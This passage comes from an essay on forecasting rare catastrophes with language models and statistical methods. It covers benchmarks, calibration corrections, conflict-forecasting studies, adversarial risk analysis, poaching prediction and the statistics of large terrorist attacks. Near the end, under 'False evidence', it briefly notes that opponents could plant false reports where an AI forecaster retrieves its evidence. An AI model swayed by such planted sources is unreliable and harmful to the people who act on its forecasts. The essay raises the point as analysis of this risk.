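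Copying market prices can't be the whole explanation, however. Alur and colleagues withheld market prices from their system, AIA Forecaster, but let it search the news. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.085, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. On 1,610 harder questions from busy markets, its full version scored 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the price. The system has some skill of its own, but less than a busy market. Many rare catastrophes have no busy market, so any skill that depends on seeing a good price would not carry over to them.

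### What an average score can hide

A system could match superforecasters' overall Brier score while making tenfold errors on every rare event. Suppose it gives a 0.3% chance to events that happen 3% of the time. This error adds (0.03 − 0.003)², or about 0.0007, to its expected Brier score on each such question. If a tenth of the questions were of this kind, its average score would worsen by about 0.00007. On one set of 498 ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that is almost fifty times as large but was not statistically significant.

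ForecastBench contains many questions with low probabilities. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. With about 3,200 resolved questions, this might leave 800 close to zero. If a system gave each of these a 1% probability and was well calibrated, about eight of the events would happen. If the true rate were 3%, about 24 would happen, so the benchmark has enough questions to reveal a threefold error at 1%. At 0.1%, the expected number of events is less than one, and none would happen about 45% of the time even if the forecasts were perfect.

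Many of these questions also have low probabilities because public information has nearly settled them, which is not why a surprise attack is improbable. For example, a bill that has not reached a vote two days before the deadline will almost certainly not pass in time. Good forecasts on such questions are weak evidence that a system can forecast events that would come without warning. Dominus also found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worse when it was close to 0% or 100%.

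### Training and averaging

Developers can try to calibrate an AI forecaster by training the language model, averaging several of its answers, or correcting the final number.

In training, the language model answers questions whose outcomes are known and receives a reward based on a score. The choice of score matters much more for rare events than for common ones. If an event has a 0.1% chance, forecasting 1% instead adds an average of 0.00008 to the Brier score, which is 0.03% of the penalty for a forecast of 50%. With the log score, the same error adds an average of 0.0067, or about 1% of the penalty for 50%. Relative to that penalty, the log score therefore penalizes the error roughly thirty times as much, but the model still needs examples to learn from. One forecasting model of this type learned from 5,120 questions based on news articles. If each of those events had had a 0.1% chance,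 only about five would have happened.

Averaging helps because language models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. In Alur and colleagues' tests, the score improved from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs and 0.1138 for the median. The choice between mean and median hardly mattered there, but it can matter a lot for a rare event. Suppose nine runs give 0.1% and the tenth, which has found a worrying report, gives 5%. The median is 0.1%, the average on the log-odds scale is 0.15%, and the ordinary mean is 0.59%. The right choice depends on whether the tenth run found something real or made a mistake.

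In AIA Forecaster, a supervising model looks for disagreements between multiple forecasting runs, searches for facts that might settle them, and replaces the runs' average only if it has high confidence in its own answer. This improved the overall score, whereas a supervisor that only read the forecasts and reasoned about them did worse than a simple average, often because it gave too much weight to outliers. Rare catastrophes are hard for any supervisor because the one run that detects the danger will look like an outlier.

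### Correcting the final number

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, meaning that they give forecasts too close to 50%. Their system therefore multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3, about 1.73:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the forecast before the correction and p′ the forecast after it. They took the value √3 from earlier research to avoid fitting the correction too closely to their own test questions. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The table shows what the formula does to different forecasts.

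| Before | After | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% | 157 |

The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, where the formula makes moderate changes and many outcomes are available to show that they help. Below 1%, it makes its largest proportional changes, with almost no evidence to support them. If events given 1% happen 1% of the time, changing the forecast to 0.035% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, too little for a benchmark of a few hundred questions to detect. But someone deciding whether to prepare for an attack would see the estimated risk fall from one in 100 to one in 2,900.

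Some of the caution that the formula removes may also be justified. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts 95% instead of 100% because something unexpected might happen. This is too cautious on everyday questions, but most of the risk of a rare catastrophe may come from something the forecaster has overlooked, which is what the remaining 5% allows for.

Other standard corrections behave quite differently near zero. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested a version of Platt scaling that uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds:

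p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ap + B)),

where A and B are fitted to past questions. This curve can't go below its value at p = 0. With A = 4 and B = −3, for example, a forecast of 0.1% becomes 4.8% and a forecast of 1% becomes 4.9%, so the correction erases nearly all of the difference between them. Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a rising series of steps to the observed frequencies. If none of the events with the lowest forecasts happened, the lowest step is zero, and the system will call every such event impossible. A developer could choose any of these methods on the basis of its average score without noticing that they disagree completely about a forecast of 0.1%.

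Researchers also disagree about which way the correction should go. Dai and colleagues found that language models were overconfident, with forecasts too far from 50%, while Alur and colleagues found them too cautious. Both may be right about the systems they tested, because Dai and colleagues mostly corrected single answers, while Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs, which moves forecasts towards 50%. Correcting an overconfident system means multiplying its log-odds by a number below one. Multiplying by 1/√3 turns a forecast of 1% into 6.6%, almost 200 times the 0.035% that multiplying by √3 gives.

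Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, adjusts each forecast based on its question instead of applying one curve to every subject. A small language model takes the question and the original forecast as input and outputs a probability distribution over the event's chance of happening. The distribution's average is the new forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts.

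On 1,614 later questions, the new calibrator reduced the average gap between the forecasts of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the observed frequencies from 10.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers then tried the methods on questions from Kalshi, a betting site that had supplied none of the training data. For one model, the new calibrator narrowed the gap from 9.7 to 5.9 points, but Platt scaling widened it to 14.8 and isotonic regression to 14.1. Ordinary corrections can therefore worsen calibration on a different set of questions, even when those questions are about everyday events rather than wars.

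The new method may work better on unfamiliar subjects because it uses the question's text, but it has little to learn from below 1%. It receives the Metaculus forecasts sorted into 100 bins, and if the bins are equally wide, it cannot distinguish a human forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.9%. The researchers also restricted the shape of its distributions to prevent extreme predictions. Each distribution is a mixture of five simpler ones, and under this restriction a component can average 0.1% only if it is as narrow as the distribution Laplace's rule gives after about a thousand cases without an event. These choices are sensible for everyday questions, but they determine what the calibrator does with very small probabilities more than any data does.

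### Growth that breaks

Forecasts of how large something will be raise a different problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a class of questions on which more capable language models make worse forecasts. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index of general ability. For each quantity, a model had to give its 10th, 25th, 50th (median), 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 5,000 cases, for example, means the model estimates a 10% chance of more than 5,000.

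The first test used ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark built on FreeCiv, a strategy game in which players build empires. AI players compete against each other, and the researchers stop the game at a certain turn, give the forecasting model a written report on the state of the world, and ask it about later turns. Since every game is new, no model can have seen the outcome during training. The questions cover each empire's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score.

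The researchers measured the correlation between models' ranking by ability and their ranking by forecasting, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). At the shortest horizon the correlation was 0.67, so more capable models tended to forecast better. At the longest it was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02), so they tended to forecast worse. This reversal appeared in all four quantities that often collapse in the game, such as treasuries, which fell more than 40% below their peak in 91% of the games. It did not appear in the overall score or in the number of technologies, which can't fall.

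To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. The models saw only the first 60 numbers, without being told what they were, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Abler models did worse on these forecasts (correlation −0.62). They did better in a control test where the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar fall (correlation 0.61). An unexpected fall therefore makes abler models do worse only if the growth before it is accelerating.

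The abler models recognised the exponential trend and extended it further. Their 90th percentiles rose steeply with the trend while their 10th percentiles stayed about where they were. This is costly under the rule for scoring percentiles. If u is the stated 90th percentile and y the outcome, the penalty is

0.9 × (y − u) if y is above u, and 0.1 × (u − y) if y is below u.

Suppose an intervention works and there are 500 cases. A 90th percentile of 5,000 then costs 450, and one of 5 million costs 499,950.

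A yes-or-no question can hide this difference entirely. If both forecasts gave a 90% chance of more than 1,000 cases, both would get a Brier score of 0.81 on that question. In the game worlds, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) but worse on the CRPS, which covers every threshold. When the researchers converted the percentile forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into answers to yes-or-no questions, the more capable models again did better (a correlation of 0.50). ForecastBench and most similar benchmarks have used only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

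The most convincing real-world test used measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. It included all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season, not just the severe ones. The models were given 12 weeks of case counts. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41, with a confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.03). The reversal also appeared for Covid-19, hyperinflation and American house prices before the crash. The researchers chose those cases because the trend was known to have broken, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. There was no clear effect for influenza, which usually grows less explosively.

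Telling the models what the data described helped in some cases but not others. More capable models had tended to make worse forecasts, and telling them that the measles data described a communicable disease almost eliminated this pattern at 20 weeks. For Covid-19, naming the country and start date reversed the pattern, so that more capable models made better forecasts (a correlation of 0.39). For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still extended the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

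The models in the main tests used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The reversal in the game worlds was stronger among models that did reason, so a lack of reasoning doesn't seem to explain the result. An experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that both size and training contribute. Training the model to follow instructions made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller version and in 63% for the larger one.

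These results concern growth trends that break, not attacks. A surprise attack may follow no curve that a model could extend, and an attacker, unlike an epidemic, might change course because of a forecast. The closest parallel in war is the death toll of an escalating conflict that may end in a ceasefire, which Merrill and colleagues did not test. The abler models expected too much disaster in ordinary seasons, the opposite of the error people usually fear, and their high estimates were closer to the truth in severe seasons. The study's highest percentile was the 90th, so it doesn't show how the models would estimate a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Its main lesson for rare catastrophes is that a better score on yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee better forecasts of how bad things could get.

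### One answer for each type of country

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict conflict escalation, defined as deaths in a country over the next 30 days exceeding the recent level by more than 30%. The test covered 22 countries and 660 cases, 132 of them escalations. The language models received only the country's name and the dates. The study compared them with a logistic regression that used eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the last two weeks had been worse than the two before, but not the country's identity.

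Nemkova grouped the countries by English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations the forecaster predicted (higher is better).

| Forecaster | Least covered | Middle | Most covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
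| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, and in every month for Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti, Mali and Palestine. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

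This is largely to be expected from the design. A country's name can be a good guide to how violent it usually is, but the question was whether violence would rise above that level. The date was the only input to the models that changed from month to month, while the regression had the latest death counts. The second test, in which the models also received three months of event counts, is more informative because their scores fell in most groups. But those counts predated the period the regression used and did not include deaths. The comparison therefore shows that these models made poor use of a few raw numbers, not that they would do worse than a regression with the same information.

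The study also doesn't measure calibration, because the models answered only yes or no. In the least covered countries, 25% of the cases were escalations, so a forecaster who said 25% every time would have been calibrated there. Llama's "yes" doesn't show whether it would have given a probability of 30% or 90%.

Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and neither could search for news. In a live test by Alur and colleagues on 64 markets that closed in August 2025, their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. ForecastBench offers some indirect evidence about current systems. In May 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on its dataset questions as a whole, some of which are about conflict. But those questions also cover share prices and economic statistics, so the average could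 hide a weakness on conflict.

### Forecasts during a war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on the war that followed the Israeli and American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. At each moment, the models received only the news published before it, which grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The war began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised its course.

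On 27 February, all of the models rated an American strike as a serious possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a military build-up of that size was hard to reverse without losing credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, and rated continued sanctions and diplomacy as more likely. All three had the same articles but differed on whether the build-up was a bluff, and governments often try to mislead each other about that. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics with many actors. The models at first predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, then shifted towards a longer war as more news arrived.

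This is useful evidence that current models can reason sensibly about a crisis, but it is little help in judging their calibration. All 42 questions concern one war, so their outcomes are closely related. The researchers picked the moments because something important had happened, and selecting by outcome makes events look more common than they are. One question for 27 February even included the name of the coming American operation. A model that always predicted escalation would do well on this set, and the study has no comparable set for the many crises that ended in talks. One question did cover a truly rare catastrophe, the use of nuclear weapons, but a single question can't test a small probability. Li and colleagues themselves say the questions are not a conventional benchmark.

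### Adding a language model to an existing forecast

Governments and aid agencies that already have a statistical forecast may not need a language model that can beat it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, asked when a language model can improve a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. If g is the existing forecast and f the language model's, the combined forecast is

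h = g + λ(f − g),

where the weight λ determines how far to move from one towards the other. The best weight depends on whether the two forecasts disagree in the cases where the existing one is wrong. If y is the outcome, the weight that minimises the Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E stands for the average over all questions. If the language model tends to be higher than g when g is too low, and lower when g is too high, λ is positive and the combination helps, even if f is the worse forecast on its own.

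The researchers tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four freely available language models without search access. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet combining its forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing ones by 3.35% (confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The language models received an average weight of 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in those with the most. Showing the language model the existing forecast roughly halved the benefit of combining the two, probably because the model's forecast then repeated information already in the existing one. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but not statistically significant.

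The combination lowered the Brier score of an ensemble of statistical models from 0.155 to 0.149 on the 72 questions from ACLED's data on political violence. This is encouraging for conflict forecasting, but 72 questions are too few to establish that the gain is real.

The method has the same weakness at low probabilities as the corrections described earlier, because the questions that determine the weight are mostly about more likely events. Suppose a statistical model gives an attack a 0.1% chance and a language model gives it 3%. With a weight of 0.20 on the language model, the combined forecast is 0.68%, almost seven times the statistical estimate. This may be a great improvement if the language model's forecast is based on reports of troops at the border. But if the model gives about 3% to anything alarming, combining the two makes a good forecast much worse. The weight is the same in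 both cases because it is an average over thousands of other questions.

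## Opponents who choose when and where to strike

People who plan attacks usually consider what the defenders expect, whereas a measles season peaks at the same time whether or not anyone has forecast it. This affects both what a learned forecasting system can learn from the past and how long its forecasts stay true. Its training data show where attackers struck given the defences of the time, so a target may have no recorded attacks only because it was guarded. Planners also tend to prefer whatever the defenders consider unlikely, as with a surprise nuclear attack.

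### Two targets and one team of guards

Suppose a city has one team of guards for two targets, a stadium and a market. An attack would kill 300 people at the stadium or 100 at the market if the target were unguarded. It would kill nobody if the target were guarded. The attackers want to kill as many people as possible. They can find out how often the guards are at each target, but not where the guards will be on a given day.

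If the guards spend a share g of days at the stadium, an attack there kills 300(1 − g) people on average and an attack on the market kills 100g. Both average 75 deaths when g = 0.75. At any other g, the attackers can kill more than 75 people on average by choosing the right target, so g = 0.75 is the best the city can do.

The attackers randomise too. If they choose the stadium with probability a, the average toll is 100(1 − a) when the guards are at the stadium and 300a when they are at the market. These are equal at a = 0.25. When both sides randomise this way, neither can gain by changing its plan alone, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. The attackers strike the market three times as often as the stadium because the guards are usually at the stadium, the more valuable target.

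Suppose the city instead starts by keeping the guards at the stadium on 90% of days. An attack on the stadium would kill 30 people on average and an attack on the market would kill 90, so the attackers always choose the market. After twenty attacks, a system that applies Laplace's rule to the record gives the stadium a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance of being next. The city follows the forecast and moves the guards to the market on 90% of days. By the system's figures, the average toll should fall from 90 to about 22. But the attackers notice the change and switch to the stadium, where they kill 270 people on average.

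Backtesting on the twenty attacks would not have revealed the problem, because the forecast was accurate while the guards stayed where they were. More data of the same kind would have pushed the estimated probability of an attack on the stadium closer to zero. The system could learn from the new attacks, but if the city then moved the guards back, the attackers would return to the market.

Attackers can also choose the day. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% on any given day. Attempts on random days would succeed half the time. An attacker with a threshold of 50% would succeed 75% of the time after waiting two days on average, and one with a threshold of 90% would succeed 95% of the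 time after waiting ten. Security tests on random days are therefore a poor guide to how often a patient attacker would succeed.

### The dispute over fixed attack probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, explain how it ranked 28 biological agents. Experts gave a probability to each step of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. A computer model multiplied the probabilities along each possible path and combined them with estimates of the harm. In its simplest form, this kind of analysis uses the formula

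risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequences.

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and needlessly complicated models, and questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour. According to the review's draft, which DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Attack probabilities that experts fix in advance stay the same when defences change, whereas a model of what terrorists want and know would update them.

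Parnell and colleagues, all members of the council's committee, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the council's main one, because any specific scenario has a small probability, and a thousand such scenarios can still add up to a large and accurate total. The danger is that experts give a low probability to a step that a determined group would make sure happened.

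DHS answered that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists would know which choices do the most harm, which the government's own models could not always predict. This objection is good because people act on the consequences they expect. DHS added that a second, simpler method had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what terrorists would do.

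Ezell, Bennett and colleagues gave a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Both sides had earlier work to defend, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Brown had served on the committee that criticised it. Ezell and colleagues argued that analysts who avoid numbers use words instead, with worse results. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

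They accepted that terrorists adapt, but proposed estimating probabilities for the present defences and revising the estimates whenever the defences change. In the example of the stadium and the market, the 4.5% forecast was reasonable for the old guard plan, but the city was wrong to keep using it for the new one. For a learned system, though, the revision is the hard part, because its data cover only defences that someone has tried. A forecast for a new defence has to come from a theory of how the attackers will respond.

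### When the attackers know more

Brown and Cox replied with an example in which the attackers investigate their options first. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both plans to 200,000. An analyst who assumes that attackers choose the plan more likely to succeed would put the probability that they choose B at 100% and defend only against B.

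But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work. They choose B in the 60% of cases where it would and A in the other 40%, although the analyst gave A no chance of being used. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives whenever an attack would succeed, which happens with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so it saves 576,000 on average.

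Brown and Cox concluded that defenders often can't determine the correct attack probabilities and should choose defences that hold up across the whole plausible range. This is sensible advice for a single decision with enormous stakes, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing everything the attackers know. If analysts think there is a 50% chance that the attackers can test plan B, they should give A a probability of 20%, and over many such cases that could be exactly right. With these numbers, splitting the defence saves more lives on average only if the chance that the attackers can test B is above 62.5%.

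Their second example is more worrying for systems that learn from records. It uses invented data on two types of attack by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A system trained on the bottom row would rate type A as four times more likely to succeed than type B. But both groups succeed more often with type B, and type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If the defender strengthens its defences against type A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The system could avoid this error if its data showed which attackers were elite, but attackers have good reason to hide that.

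Attackers may also react to the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine a group that reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks, avoids the top two because guards will be ready and the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. The attack that the experts ranked first then does not happen. Another group, unsure of its own chances, might copy the attack that the experts rate most likely to succeed, so the top-ranked attack would happen even if the ranking were random.

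### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009 Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis, which estimates the probability of an attack by modeling the attackers' decision. It advises only the defender and treats the attackers' goals and beliefs as uncertain. Game theorists usually assume that both sides know each other's goals and beliefs, which is unrealistic when each side is trying to conceal its own.

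*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) gives a simple example in which the analyst starts with the attackers' choice. Let a failed attack be worth 0 to them, a successful attack 1, and no attack some value u in between. If they believe an attack would succeed with probability π, attacking is worth π to them on average, so they attack if π is greater than u.

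The analyst knows neither number and so describes each with a probability distribution. In the example, u has density 2(1 − u), which makes low values more likely than high ones, so the attackers are probably unhappy with doing nothing. Their π is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100% if the target is undefended, and from 10% to 40% if it is defended.

The probability of an attack is then the probability that u is below π. For a given π, this is 1 − (1 − π)². Averaged over the possible values of π, it is 92% for the undefended target and 43% for the defended one. The forecast changes with the defence, which a fixed input would not.

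It also changes with assumptions that nobody can check. If every value of u were equally likely, the same calculation would give 75% and 25%. If high values were more likely, with density 2u, it would give 58% and 7%. The problem is much worse for rare events. Suppose the density is proportional to a higher power of u, so that the attackers are usually content to do nothing. The defended target then has a 0.23% chance of attack if u averages 0.83, but a 0.01% chance if u averages 0.89. Analysts may learn from intelligence reports that a group is reluctant to attack, but they can't measure its reluctance precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

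Forecasting is harder still when attackers can't see the defences. They have to guess what the defender will do, and their guess depends on what they think the defender expects them to do, and so on without end. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning until the analyst has no more information, use a neutral distribution at that point, and check whether the advice depends on that distribution.

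Their example concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. The analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the opponents reason about the defender's choice and a 20% chance that they are of a simpler type. Simulating each type's decisions 10,000 times gives attack probabilities of 84% for the first type and 39% for the second, for a weighted average of 75%. With the example's costs and benefits, marshals are worthwhile whenever the probability is above 31%, so the analyst could be far from calibrated and still give good advice. There is no such margin when the true probability might be 0.2% or 0.01% and the decision depends on which it is.

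Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that the method gives more precise estimates than asking experts directly for attack probabilities. In their simulations, the variance was about 0.00002, compared with 0.056 for direct estimates. But 0.00002 is the sampling variance of any simulation with 10,000 draws when the probability is two thirds. More draws would reduce it further, no matter how wrong the assumptions about the attackers were. A better test would compare the forecasts with outcomes. This should be possible for common events, since Ríos Insua and colleagues note that nearly 30% of the questions in one earlier study of expert judgement involved adversaries.

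### Forecasting poachers

Park rangers have opponents who adapt, but they also have plenty of data. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, plans patrols and predicts where poachers will set snares. It divides a park into one-kilometre squares and learns from features such as roads, rivers, animal density and past patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the project, describes an early eight-month test in 27 areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda.

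Xu, Gholami and colleagues (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019) ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the system could not succeed by repeating known hotspots. They sorted these areas into high, medium and low predicted risk and sent rangers to all three without telling them which was which. The table shows how many of the patrolled squares yielded signs of poaching.

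| Field test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The Cambodian results are more convincing because the rangers covered similar distances in each group. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked much further in the high-risk squares, perhaps because they also suspected poaching there, and longer patrols find more snares. In the first test there, they found poaching in 0.08 squares per kilometre walked in the high-risk group and 0.16 in the other two groups. This comparison understates the model's performance, since a second kilometre in the same square adds less than the first, but it still means the first test is little evidence in the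 model's favour.

These tests only compared groups of squares, so they measured discrimination, not calibration. Calibration would be hard to check even here, because rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares. A system can at best learn how often rangers will find poaching, which is much less often than poaching occurs.

*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) analysed records from the two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016 to find out how poachers respond to patrols. The model gave each square its own underlying attractiveness to poachers and allowed for current patrol effort, which affects how many snares rangers find. In every version of the analysis, more patrolling in the past was associated with less poaching later. One standard deviation more patrolling in a year reduced the odds of finding poaching the next year by 4% to 26%, depending on the version.

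The researchers gave no margins of error, and earlier studies had mostly found no clear deterrent effect. They also found that poaching was more likely in a square if rangers had previously found more poaching in neighbouring squares, which they interpreted as poachers moving away from patrols. They may be right, but poaching that spreads for any other reason would produce the same pattern. The evidence for displacement is therefore weaker than the evidence for deterrence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) starts from both effects in planning patrols.

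If these estimates are roughly right, poachers adapt far less than the attackers in the stadium and market example. Poachers rarely meet rangers and may learn about patrols mainly from missing snares. A forecast that is wrong by a quarter after the patrols change is still useful, and the next season's data can correct it. Terrorists who spend a year planning one attack have more reason to study the defences.

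It can also be hard to tell whether opponents have adapted at all. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) describes a test in north-eastern China in which rangers who followed a model's predictions found 22 snares in two days. Over the next four months, they found only seven in 34 patrols. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to tougher government policy on poaching, but poachers might also have moved away from the patrols, or the first two days might have been lucky. Each explanation implies a different forecast for the following season.

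### False evidence

Opponents can also interfere with what a forecaster sees. In 1944 the Allies used double agents and dummy equipment to persuade German intelligence that the main landing in France would be near Calais. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises that made its real preparations look routine.

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance, and troop movements are visible before 90% of attacks and in 5% of other periods. By Bayes' theorem, seeing no movements lowers the probability of attack to 0.1%. But if the attacker can hide its movements in six cases out of ten, seeing none lowers it only to 0.7%. An analyst who learned from opponents that did not hide their movements would underestimate the risk more than sixfold. The attacker could also stage movements when it has no plan to attack. If movements were then visible in 20% of other periods, seeing them would mean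 a 4% chance of attack instead of 15%.

AI forecasters face the same problem with the articles they retrieve. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a model that gathers its own evidence also has to judge whether its sources are valid. The survey also reviews findings that small changes in the input can alter forecasts. An opponent could place false reports where a system is likely to find them, or publish so many that a true report is hard to notice. Averaging ten runs would not help much if they all used the same false report, nor would comparing several articles that all repeated it.

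A system's past performance offers little reassurance that it can resist deception. Hardly anyone has a reason to plant false evidence about most tournament questions, so a system can earn an excellent score by treating its sources as accurate. The incentive to deceive it grows when a government starts to rely on it, and is greatest just before an attack. Developers can reduce the risk by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as satellite images of supplies that an army would need only for a real invasion. But they can't use ordinary questions to estimate how often deception will succeed on the few questions where an opponent tries hard.

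### Stable totals and shifting targets

Even if attackers move from one target to another, the total number of attacks might stay steady enough to forecast. Clauset and Woodard (2013) provide the best evidence for this in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest event. Clauset and Woodard fitted several heavy-tailed curves to the sizes of the larger attacks, and repeated this on random resamples of the data to allow for uncertainty in the fit.

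They estimated an 11% to 35% chance that a record like this would contain at least one attack as deadly as that of 2001. They got a similar result using only data up to 1998. An analyst in 1998 could therefore have seen that an attack on this scale was a realistic possibility, without knowing who would carry it out, where or how. Their method includes nothing about targets, defences or terrorists' goals.

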